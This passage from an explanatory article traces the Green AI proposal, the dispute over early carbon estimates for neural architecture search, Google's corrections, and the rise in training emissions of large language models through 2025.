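# Criticism of Green AI and Later Reassessments of AI's Energy and Carbon Footprint

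## What did Green AI claim, and what was its case?

Green AI is AI research that obtains new results without increasing the amount of computation used, and ideally while reducing it. Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni introduced the term in *Green AI* (2019) as the opposite of Red AI, their name for research that gains accuracy by using massive amounts of computation. They did the work at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle.

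"Green AI" became a reference point in a long debate over how much energy AI uses and how much that matters. Researchers at Google replied in 2021 and 2022 that widely cited carbon estimates were far too high, and that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink. Others argued that the new capabilities of larger models justified the resources they required. The debate has since shifted to the energy used to run AI models and the growth of data centers.

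Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to judge a new method by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They proposed that every published result include a "price tag", the cost of developing, training and running the model, so that other researchers would have a baseline to improve on. Their smaller requests were that researchers plot accuracy against computation and against the amount of training data, that conference reviewers give credit for efficiency even when a paper sets no accuracy record, and that organizations keep releasing trained models so that others need not train them again.

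The version of *Green AI* that *Communications of the ACM* published in November 2020 defines Green AI as research that treats efficiency as a primary criterion alongside accuracy. This is slightly weaker than the 2019 definition, because a project can meet it and still use more computation than the previous project did.

### Computation, energy and carbon

The models at issue are neural networks, which turn an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. Their parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018, had roughly 350 million parameters, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. During training, the network processes many examples and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference means running the trained model to answer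 a query or do a task. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computation for inference and about half for research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each one an addition or multiplication. Schwartz and colleagues wrote FPO instead, because others use "FLOPs" in more than one sense. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, counts the operations used to train ResNet, an image-recognition network. One forward pass through the network takes 11.4 billion pairs of additions and multiplications. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied this by two, because each pair is two operations, and by three, because training also needs a backward pass to compute adjustments to the network. They then multiplied by the 1.2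 million images and the 128 passes through the whole set, for a total of about 10 billion billion operations.

The carbon emitted by a given number of operations depends on the chips, the data center and the electricity supply. A chip's design affects how much electricity it uses, and the building uses more. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* explains that a value of 1.0 would mean all the energy reached the equipment, and that anything above that goes to cooling, lighting and other uses. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, usually measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale.

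*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) applies this chain to Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute. If the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training draw 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the paper multiplies that by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and by a PUE of 1.2 to include the building, for a total of 2,088 kilowatt-hours. The Texas data center's electricity carried 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so this would emit about 693 kilograms. Using electricity half as carbon-intensive would halve the emissions without changing the model.

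### The cost equation

Schwartz and colleagues condensed their account of where the computation goes into one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is a research result. E is the cost of processing a single example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments researchers run to choose the model's hyperparameters, the settings (such as the number of layers) that they fix before training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Because the three quantities multiply, a result costs 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 times as much if a team doubles the cost of processing each example, doubles its dataset and runs ten experiments instead of one.

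Computation per example, the amount of training data and the number of experiments were all rising in 2019. BERT-large took four days to train on 64 of Google's specialized chips. XLNet, a language model with a similar architecture, took two and a half days on 512 chips, which is five times as many chip-days. This was partly because its training procedure did more computation per example and partly because it learned from 32 billion word-pieces, compared with 3 billion for BERT-large. A Google team had also trained 12,800 networks in a neural architecture search, which automatically tries many designs to find a better one.

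"Green AI" called the equation a simplification, since some settings take more computation to try than others and a team may go through its dataset many times. The equation also covers only the computation needed to produce a research result. It leaves out the number of queries that a finished model will answer for the public, which matters a good deal for a product with a billion users.

H was the factor with the least evidence behind it, since researchers seldom reported their failed and preliminary runs. Later work has filled in some of that gap and supports Green AI's case. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put the impact of developing one series of models at about 50% of the impact of training it. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that development took 82.2% of GPU time, excluding the generation of synthetic training data, so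 the whole project used between five and six times the computing time of the final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research computing budgets that commercial developers spent on the final training of released models: 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively.

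These numbers do not measure H exactly, because many of the experiments were smaller than a full training run and some tested data or training methods rather than hyperparameters. Denain and Wu also measured spending, not operations. They note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the gap in operations is probably narrower. Still, pricing only the final run misses most of the cost.

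### The evidence that AI research had turned red

The best-known number in the paper is a 300,000-fold rise in training computation between 2012 and 2018. Schwartz and colleagues took it from OpenAI's analysis, which runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, to the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI estimated that computation doubled every 3.4 months. At that pace, a 300,000-fold rise, or about 18 doublings, takes a little over five years. At the older pace of one doubling every two years, computation would have grown only about sixfold in that time.

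Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, an error too small to matter for a trend of this size. Their selection of models matters more. They chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", so the trend describes the most compute-intensive projects and is a poor guide to the ordinary paper. They acknowledged this and listed important results that had needed very little compute. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used roughly 250 times less computation than the architecture search. The trend also ends with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large project. Growth has nevertheless continued at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training computation of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with roughly tenfold a year in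 OpenAI's data.

Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences to show that AI researchers cared more about accuracy than efficiency. They noted what each paper's authors presented as their main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from ACL (on language), 80% from NeurIPS (on machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (on computer vision). New efficiency results appeared in 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers. The figure for NeurIPS was 55%, but only because Schwartz and colleagues counted theoretical results about how quickly an algorithm learns.

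Sixty papers is a small sample, perhaps twenty per conference, so the differences between conferences mean little. The overall lean toward accuracy is too strong to be an accident of sampling. But the survey is evidence of what researchers advertised, while the claim about Red AI concerns how much compute they used. The survey cannot establish that the accuracy papers used a lot, since a researcher can pursue accuracy on a single GPU.

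A later survey gives more direct evidence of how rarely papers report their computation, energy use or emissions. Henderson and colleagues (2020), as cited in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026), looked at 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019. None reported carbon emissions, one reported energy use, and 17 reported any measure of computation. Attention to the subject has grown since. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review that shares the original paper's title, counted 6 articles focused on measuring AI's energy use in 2019 and 24 in 2024.

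The last piece of evidence was that larger models and datasets bring diminishing returns. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, ResNeXt used almost 35% more operations per image than its predecessor, ResNet, and improved accuracy by 0.5%. Schwartz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared ResNets of different depths, which isolates the effect of size. They also cited Facebook researchers who had trained a model on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images and found that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of images. If one gain takes ten times the data, the next gain of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount.

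The diminishing returns are real, but they support less than they might seem to. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point but halves the number of errors, so whether the returns look small depends on which measure one uses. Benchmark scores also don't show how useful an improvement is to anyone. Researchers soon fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the relation between computation and error, and many took these as a reason to build larger models.

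Schwartz and colleagues called Red AI research valuable but "overly dominant". They granted that heavy investment in models still improved performance, though at a falling rate, and they left open whether or where the gains would run out. They proposed Green AI as a "valuable option not an exclusive mandate".

### Why count operations?

Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure of efficiency that would allow a fair comparison between models from different laboratories, at different times and on different hardware. They rejected four candidates that did not meet this requirement.

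Carbon emissions are what environmentalists want to reduce, but they depend on the local power supply, so two teams running identical code in different places would report different numbers. Electricity use avoids that problem but varies with the chip. Running time also varies with the chip, and with what other jobs the machine is running. The number of parameters doesn't depend on hardware, but it is a poor guide to the amount of computation because networks use their parameters in different ways. AlexNet, for example, had more parameters than ResNet but needed far fewer operations. Counting operations avoids these problems. Researchers can calculate the count from the model's design, and "Green AI" argued that it tracks both energy use and running time.

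The 2019 version of "Green AI" acknowledged some limits of counting operations. The count ignores memory, which can add to energy use and cost, and it depends on how well a programmer has implemented the model. The revised journal version acknowledged a larger limit. The count also leaves out the energy needed to move data between the parts of a computer, so it does not always match energy use or running time. Later critics put more emphasis on this gap.

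The choice of FLOPs matters to the whole dispute because a laboratory that moves its training to a cleaner grid, or buys more efficient chips, cuts its emissions without lowering its FLOP count. FLOPs make sense if the aim is to compare the ideas in research papers, but they are a rather indirect measure of harm to the climate.

### Climate and access

Schwartz and colleagues combined two arguments, either of which could hold without the other. The first, an environmental argument, was that more computation uses more electricity and so emits more carbon. To gauge the size of the problem, they relied on an estimate for several language models that Emma Strubell and colleagues had published earlier in 2019. They anticipated the reply that cloud companies buy carbon credits, but doubted that credits do as much good as using less energy.

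Green AI's other argument is that expensive research shuts out students and academics, particularly in emerging economies. Nobody could reproduce the best BERT-large results on a single GPU. The June 2019 release of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that supplied some of XLNet's training text, was 242 terabytes, which is expensive even to store. Green AI aimed to make it possible for "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to write a paper that a leading conference would accept.

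More efficient methods reduce emissions and make research more accessible, as does releasing trained models for others to reuse. Clean electricity lowers emissions but doesn't make research more accessible to undergraduates. Subsidized computing lets more people take part but adds to emissions unless the power is clean. OpenAI's analysis ended with a similar proposal, recommending that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive.

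Critics of Green AI have mostly responded to its environmental argument, pointing to efficient chips, well-run data centers and low-carbon power. Even if they are entirely right about emissions, the argument about access still stands. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, which has probably made that argument stronger since 2019.

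## Were the early carbon estimates too high?

Green AI drew its view of the climate problem from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a paper on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. It famously estimated that a single neural architecture search at Google emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of CO2e. An average car emits about 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search was compared to "five cars".

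Google researchers showed in 2021 that the carbon estimate by Strubell and colleagues was about 88 times too high, and Strubell accepts that Google's number is closer to the truth. But the same paper put the emissions from training one real model, GPT-3, at nearly twice the disputed estimate.

### How the estimate came about

For most models, Strubell and colleagues trained the model on their own graphics processors for up to a day, sampled the hardware's power draw, and scaled up using the chips and training times that the developers had reported. They then multiplied by a PUE of 1.58, the average for data centers in 2018, and by 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the American average. Transformer (big), a translation model with 213 million parameters, came to 192 pounds. BERT came to 1,438 pounds, somewhat less than the 1,984 pounds they listed for one passenger's air travel between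 New York and San Francisco.

They did not run the architecture search themselves. A Google team led by David So had used it to find an improved transformer, the Evolved Transformer, and had reported that the search took 979 million training steps spread over about 15,000 candidate models. Strubell and colleagues knew that Transformer (big) needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2016. So they scaled up:

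979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 = 274,120 hours

A machine with eight P100s drew about 1,515 watts. Over 274,120 hours, that comes to 656,347 kilowatt-hours with the PUE included. At 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the total is 626,155 pounds.

The same table has a second row for the same search on Google's own chip for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU). So's team had reported that its base model needed 10 hours for 300,000 steps on one TPU, which implies 32,633 TPU hours for the whole search (the table lists 32,623). Google's records show 200 chips running for 6.8 days, or 32,640 TPU hours, so the computing time in this row was almost exactly right. Strubell and colleagues left the row's emissions blank because Google had not published how much power a TPU draws, and the widely quoted emissions figure came from the other row.

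The two rows are inconsistent. Running eight P100s for 274,120 hours comes to about 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times the TPU figure, but a TPU of that generation ran these models only four or five times as fast as a P100.

### Google's correction

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) traced the discrepancy to the P100 calculation's assumption of full-size training throughout. Patterson's team included everyone who had run the original search. To save time and money, the search had compared its candidates on a small proxy task, and the researchers had scaled up only the best designs.

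The proxy used the smaller Transformer (base), which needs 12 hours for 100,000 steps, while Transformer (big) needs 28, or 2.3 times as long per step. The proxy also processed an eighth as much text per step, so one P100 could do the work of eight. Together, these differences reduced the GPU time by a factor of 18.7. Even on P100s in an average American data center, the search would therefore have emitted 15.2 tons.

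The estimate falls by a further factor of almost five when it accounts for where the search actually ran, on TPUs in a Google data center in Georgia. The chips did about 3.3 times as much work per watt, and the building had a PUE of 1.10. The electricity supply didn't lower the estimate, since power in Georgia was about as carbon-intensive as the American average. The final figure is 3.2 tons, roughly the emissions from three passengers flying round trip between San Francisco and New York.

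One of Strubell's inputs was too low. She and her coauthors estimated that each P100 drew 189 watts, but Google measured 296 watts on a comparable job when it included the memory, fans and network equipment.

As VentureBeat pointed out at the time, Google had an interest in the result because it sells cloud computing and AI services. But the largest part of the correction, the factor of 18.7, follows from training speeds and settings that were already published, so readers can check it themselves. Only the factor of five depends on Google's own measurements.

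### The 120,000-fold gap

Google also quotes a much larger ratio, with the 284 tons about 120,000 times the 2.4 kilograms it gives for training the Evolved Transformer once. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) explained that some later papers had confused the search with training the model it found. They reported that training the Evolved Transformer took two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars, when it actually took 120 TPU-hours and cost about $40. In a talk later in 2022, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, Patterson named two of these papers: *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) by Thompson and colleagues, and a 2021 review of the climate impact of computing by Freitag and colleagues.

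A search differs from a training run because researchers run it once for a given kind of problem, and anyone can then train the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to simulating an LED bulb on a supercomputer to improve its design. It would be absurd to add the emissions from the whole simulation to every bulb. They estimated that using the Evolved Transformer's design in a single later model, the chatbot Meena, saved 48.5 tons, or 15 times what the search had emitted.

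Still, Strubell's summary table made the mistake easy to make. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)" it lists Transformer (big) at 192 pounds and, directly below, "w/ neural architecture search" at 626,155 pounds. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell coauthored, reports that one of the Strubell paper's authors tweeted a table with the estimate and the press picked it up. *MIT Technology Review* claimed in a headline, quoted by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), that training "a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars". When Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, 9 of them still repeated the claim.

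The 120,000 figure also depends on Google's wind power purchases. It uses net emissions of 2.4 kilograms, calculated after Google had counted the wind power it buys for its data center in Iowa. Before those purchases, the same run emits 14.3 kilograms, and the gap shrinks by a factor of six, to about 20,000. The choice of data center also inflates Google's statement that the search emitted some 1,300 times as much as training the resulting model. The search used 7,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity and the training run used 30, a ratio of 250. The papers that confused the search with the training run were badly wrong under any accounting.

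### The formula, worked for GPT-3

Patterson and colleagues reduced the calculation to two lines:

Energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tons of CO2e) = energy (kWh) × kilograms of CO2e per kWh ÷ 1,000

They applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. Training took 14.8 days, or about 355 hours, on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Each chip drew 330 watts, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment, and the PUE was 1.10. That gives about 1,290 megawatt-hours. At 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are about 552 tons.

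Some of these inputs are more certain than others. OpenAI supplied the speed and power of the chips and the PUE. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from an Nvidia press release, but an error in it would not change the estimate, because half as many chips would have needed twice as long. The carbon intensity matters much more because the estimated emissions are directly proportional to it. Patterson and colleagues used the American average for Microsoft's data center. At the net figure for Google's Iowa site, 0.080, the same training run would emit about 103 tons.

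Outsiders can estimate emissions reasonably well with this method if they know what ran and where. Patterson and colleagues checked two public carbon calculators against their own gross figures, and the results ranged from about half the Google figure to 2.4 times it. Rough inputs alone would not produce an error by a factor of 88, which in this case came from misunderstanding the computing job.

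The 552 tons are nearly twice the disputed 284, or almost ten car lifetimes, and unlike the 284, they come from training one model. So "five cars" was far too high for the search and, within about a year, too low for the largest language model. For later models, Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's report of 1,248 tons for its Gemma family and Meta's report of 11,390 tons for Llama 3, which is 40 times the 284-ton estimate. The smallest training job in Strubell's paper emitted 26 pounds, so the range is too wide for a single number for "training an AI model" to mean much.

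### Strubell's reply

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, coauthored both the 2021 paper and its 2022 successor, and he publicly raised the faulty estimate several times. Strubell replied in a Twitter thread in 2022 or later. She called his estimates "technically more correct than mine", but attributed this primarily to his access to Google's proprietary information. She wrote that her estimate had been reasonable given what was public in 2019, when she was a graduate student. She objected to much more senior researchers raising the error whenever they could, and said that this turned attention to "an old, irrelevant estimate" while companies were deploying far larger models. She also wrote that her dealings with Dean and Patterson, after she joined Google part-time in 2020, contributed to her decision to leave.

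In *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2023), she said that the Google team had asked her to comment on an early draft and that she had urged them to publish their actual numbers. She also pointed to the blanks in her table as proof that she had never claimed to know what the TPUs emitted.

The defense that the necessary information was private is only partly right. It explains the factor of five but not the factor of 18.7, because So's published paper described the proxy task and Strubell's own TPU row already used the smaller model's speed. However, Patterson and colleagues conceded that the details were scattered over several subsections and hard to piece together, so the mistake was understandable.

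Her complaint about misplaced attention is stronger, though it applies better to the talks than to the papers. The 2021 paper discusses five large models at length, including GPT-3, and its acknowledgements credit Strubell with suggesting this. But in *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, a keynote at a chip conference, Dean and Vahdat (2023) still presented her estimate as an "example of misinformation in this space". That seems unfair, because her paper stated its assumptions about hardware and electricity. Dean and Vahdat also accused Strubell and her co-authors of failing to understand that a search is needed only once, a confusion that the 2021 paper had blamed on the popular press.

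*Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), by Strubell, three of Green AI's four authors (Jesse Dodge, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith) and others, reported measurements of the electricity that training jobs used in Microsoft's cloud. A partial training run of a language model with 6.1 billion parameters consumed about 13.8 megawatt-hours in eight days. The researchers calculated that their jobs would have produced more than three times the emissions in the most carbon-intensive region as in the cleanest. Moving the start of the eight-day run by up to a day reduced emissions by less than 1.5%, whereas changing the timing of some short jobs could reduce them by more than 30%. Strubell noted in her thread that the paper's estimates for language models agree with Google's.

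### The objection to counting FLOPs

Google's second criticism was of Green AI's metric. Schwartz and colleagues counted floating-point operations (FLOPs) because the count doesn't change with the hardware. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) replied in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that FLOPs are "not a good metric", because a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a longer running time or more energy use.

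FLOPs are a poor guide to energy use mainly because chips also use energy to fetch data from memory. One access to main memory takes about 1,300 picojoules, roughly 6,000 times the 0.21 picojoules needed for a 16-bit operation. A design that does more arithmetic but fetches less data can therefore use less energy. It can also be faster, and an automated search had found models that ran faster with 2.4 times as many FLOPs. A researcher who strictly applied Green AI's measure, FLOPs, would have rejected them. At Google, machine learning accounted for 70–80% of FLOPs but only 10–15% of energy use, although this mostly reflects how much more efficient the company's specialized chips are than ordinary processors.

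Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, also at Google, made a broader version of the argument in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021). FLOPs, parameter counts and speed can rank the same models differently, so a paper that reports only one of them can make almost any design look efficient. Dehghani and colleagues recommended reporting several measures together.

These objections are correct, but they don't make FLOPs useless. The 2021 paper lists Google's figures for the operations and energy used to train four of its large models, all on the same generation of TPU. All four runs performed between 460 and 550 billion billion operations per megawatt-hour, even though two of the models activate every parameter for each word and two activate under 1%. GPT-3, trained on Nvidia's chips, managed about 240. So for large training runs, FLOPs tracked energy to within about 20% on one type of chip and to within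 a factor of two or so across two types. On the older P100s, the gap widens to a factor of about ten.

Since energy use varies with the chip, as Green AI had objected, the sensible course is to report both.

### How much of Green AI depended on the faulty figure

Very little of "Green AI" depended on Strubell's estimates. The cost equation, the growth in training computation, the survey of conference papers and the argument about access all hold without them.

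The correction did not affect the rest of Strubell's paper. Its most useful result for Green AI may be a case study that received far less press. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own earlier projects, a language-analysis model, and counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Training the model once emitted an estimated 39 pounds of CO2e, while developing it emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much. That ratio is too high for the largest models, whose developers cannot afford thousands of full-size runs, but it comes from real records and supports Green AI's demand that researchers report their experiments.

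Green AI did lose, for a time, its evidence that ordinary AI research was a serious source of emissions. An architecture search that emits as much as three air passengers isn't a major environmental problem. The case for concern then depended on the largest models and how many of them companies would train, and in 2022 Google's team predicted that the total footprint of training would level off and then fall.

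The two sides never disagreed much about what researchers should do. In their 2021 Google paper, Patterson and colleagues cite "Green AI" in agreeing that efficiency should be a criterion for publishing computationally intensive research, and they thank all four Green AI authors for their help and feedback. They also accept the argument about access, saying that training costs would still matter if data centers emitted nothing, because "cheaper training lets more people participate". They asked researchers to publish their energy use and emissions so that nobody would have to reconstruct them afterwards.

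Few developers have disclosed their models' energy use or emissions. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released since 2010 and found that direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell as commercial developers became more secretive. Academic papers rarely discuss the subject either. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a language model to check all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 and found that only about 1% mentioned a carbon footprint or any other environmental impact.

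## Did the footprint of training level off, or did larger models use up the savings?

So far, larger models have used up the savings. Training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 240 times as much electricity as training GPT-3 had in 2020, even though each unit of electricity powered almost seven times as much computation. Nobody measures the emissions of the whole field, but they have probably grown too. Better software could still change this, because developers need far less computation each year to reach a given level of ability.

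### The forecast and its condition

Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that training's footprint would shrink within the decade. They were responding to extrapolations like that of Neil Thompson and colleagues, who had warned in 2021 that training a sufficiently accurate image-recognition model would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. The predicted decline would require everyone working on machine learning to adopt four practices.

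| Practice | What it involves | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Choosing an efficient design, such as one that uses only some of its parameters for each word | 5–10 times less computation |
| Machine | Using chips designed for machine learning | 2–5 times more computation per watt |
| Mechanization | Training in an efficient cloud data center | 1.4–2 times less energy |
| Map | Choosing a location with clean electricity | 5–10 times lower emissions |

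Multiplying the top figures of the ranges gives the paper's headline savings of up to 100 times for energy and 1,000 times for emissions. Multiplying the bottom figures gives 14 times for energy and 70 times for emissions.

The main example starts with the original Transformer of 2017, trained on P100 chips in an average data center. By 2021 an architecture search had found Primer, a design that matched the Transformer's quality and ran 4.2 times as fast. Newer Google chips cut energy use by a factor of 13.7, and a more efficient data center cut it by another factor of 1.4. Together these three changes reduced energy use 83-fold. Cleaner electricity cut emissions by another factor of nine, bringing the total reduction in emissions to a factor of 747.

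That comparison holds the quality of the model fixed. It shows how much smaller the footprint of a 2017 result would have been at Google in 2021, but AI companies were spending their money on better models. The starting point was also unusually wasteful. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on machine-learning chips in an efficient data center, so two of the four practices could save little more. The savings from mechanization are especially limited. Once a building's PUE is 1.10, even a perfect building would save only another 9%.

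The paper's second example is a better test because quality improved. GLaM, a Google language model from 2021, outperformed GPT-3 while emitting about 40 tons of CO2e, compared with GPT-3's 552. It has seven times as many parameters but activates only 8% of them for each word-piece. Training it took 2.8 times less energy, and the electricity in Oklahoma, where Google trained it, was about five times cleaner, so most of the 14-fold reduction came from the choice of location. Emissions rose again with PaLM, a more capable model that Google presented in April 2022. Google also trained PaLM in Oklahoma and reported emissions of 271 tons, almost seven times GLaM's.

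Patterson and colleagues also measured the energy that machine learning used across Google, for one week each April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time it was 10–15% of the company's total, which they took as a strong sign that AI's energy use was "not skyrocketing".

This is good evidence against the most alarming claims of the time, but weaker evidence for a plateau. Google's total energy use was growing, so even with a steady share, AI's energy use was growing too. The share could also have risen by 50% and stayed within the reported range. Patterson and colleagues report about the same split between training and inference for all three years, so the energy used for training was probably growing as well.

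### The argument for scale

Other researchers defended larger models on the grounds that they worked. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this case in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but these programs eventually lost to simpler ones that made more use of search or learning. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". On this view, Green AI risked steering researchers toward clever methods that cheaper computing would soon make obsolete.

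Sutton's evidence was historical. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, supplied a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they divided the computation well between model size and data, the loss fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05:

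Loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Using a hundred times the computation cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

Schwartz and colleagues could fairly call these diminishing returns, since each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Advocates of scale emphasized how regular the curve was. It held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could train a series of small models and extrapolate from them to estimate how well a far more expensive run would do before paying for it. Both readings are correct. The formula gives the compute needed to reach a lower loss, but whether the reduction is worth that compute depends on what the model can then do, which the formula leaves out.

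GPT-3 made many people think larger models were worth the energy needed to train them. Users could give it a few examples of a task, such as translation or answering questions, and it would often do the task with no further training. Patterson and colleagues counted this as a benefit, since smaller models needed retraining for every new task. This is a rather weak environmental argument. By Strubell and colleagues' estimates, the 552 tons emitted in training GPT-3 is about as much as training BERT from scratch 850 times, and adapting BERT to a new task takes only a small fraction of a full training run. The better argument is that GPT-3 could do things that no collection of BERT models could.

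Research on scaling also showed that computation was being wasted. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computation to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models, and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion word-pieces. This took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion word-pieces. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, against 60% for Gopher. Because it was a quarter of the size, it also needed only about a quarter of the computation for each answer.

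In effect, the largest laboratories had been wasting much of their training budgets for two years. They discovered this by plotting performance against computation, as Green AI had recommended.

### Emissions per model since 2022

Developers disclose emissions for only a few models, so the record for the others consists of outside estimates.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tons. Epoch AI estimates 154,000 tons, based on an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the carbon intensity of the natural gas that powered xAI's data center in Memphis. Estimates for GPT-4 differ by a larger factor. An earlier edition of the Stanford report gave 5,184 tons, according to Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American*. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand,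 Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates about 15,000 tons, including 3,300 from manufacturing the hardware.

| Model | Year | Tons of CO2e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 552 | Google's calculation, partly from OpenAI's data |
| GLaM | 2021 | 40 | Disclosed by Google |
| PaLM | 2022 | 271 | Disclosed by Google |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184–15,000 | Outside estimates |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 | Disclosed by Meta |
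| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2025 | 1,999 | Disclosed by Meta |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816–154,000 | Outside estimates |

The disclosed figures rise steeply until 2024 and then fall. Llama 4's low total partly reflects a real gain in efficiency, because both Llama 4 models activate only some of their parameters at a time. But the total also leaves out Behemoth, the much larger model that Meta used to help train them.

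Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. It used about 240 times as much electricity, so efficiency had improved by a factor of almost seven in five years, far too little to offset the growth in computation. Even if the electricity figures are off by a factor of two or three, the increase is still very large.

The pattern is the same across other large models. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold. It finds that the power drawn by a frontier training run has therefore grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, and that the largest runs now draw more than 100 megawatts. The growth comes mostly from using more chips, since the power draw of each chip rises by only a few percent a year, according to Epoch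 AI.

xAI's failure to follow Google's advice explains only part of the increase in emissions. Running a data center on natural gas breaks Google's fourth rule, but if xAI had trained Grok 4 on electricity as clean as GLaM's, the run would still have emitted about 27,000 tons, roughly 50 times as much as training GPT-3 did.

Morand and colleagues tested the forecast on a larger sample of 234 notable models from Epoch AI's database. They calculated each model's computing time from its developer's reports or, if those were unavailable, from the model's operation count, assuming that chips ran at 27% of peak speed. Energy use and emissions per model both rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. They found that emissions would still have risen if electricity had become 25% cleaner every year from 2019, which would have made it over 80% cleaner by 2025.

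The rising trend is convincing, though individual estimates can be far off. For BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, the method gives 220 tons, compared with 50–80 in earlier work, because it assumed the wrong electricity supply. Morand and colleagues' explanation for the trend is less certain. They find that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy, and interpret this as a rebound effect, in which savings encourage extra use. But chip efficiency and training budgets both increased over time, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. The researchers' measure of software efficiency, operations per parameter, is also misleading, because Chinchilla scores far worse on it than Gopher despite getting better results from the same computation.

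The forecast has been more accurate for narrower tasks. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise in emissions within each task, and emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019. Efficiency gains can reduce a task's footprint once it has a good enough solution, but general-purpose language models have no comparable stopping point.

### The total for the field

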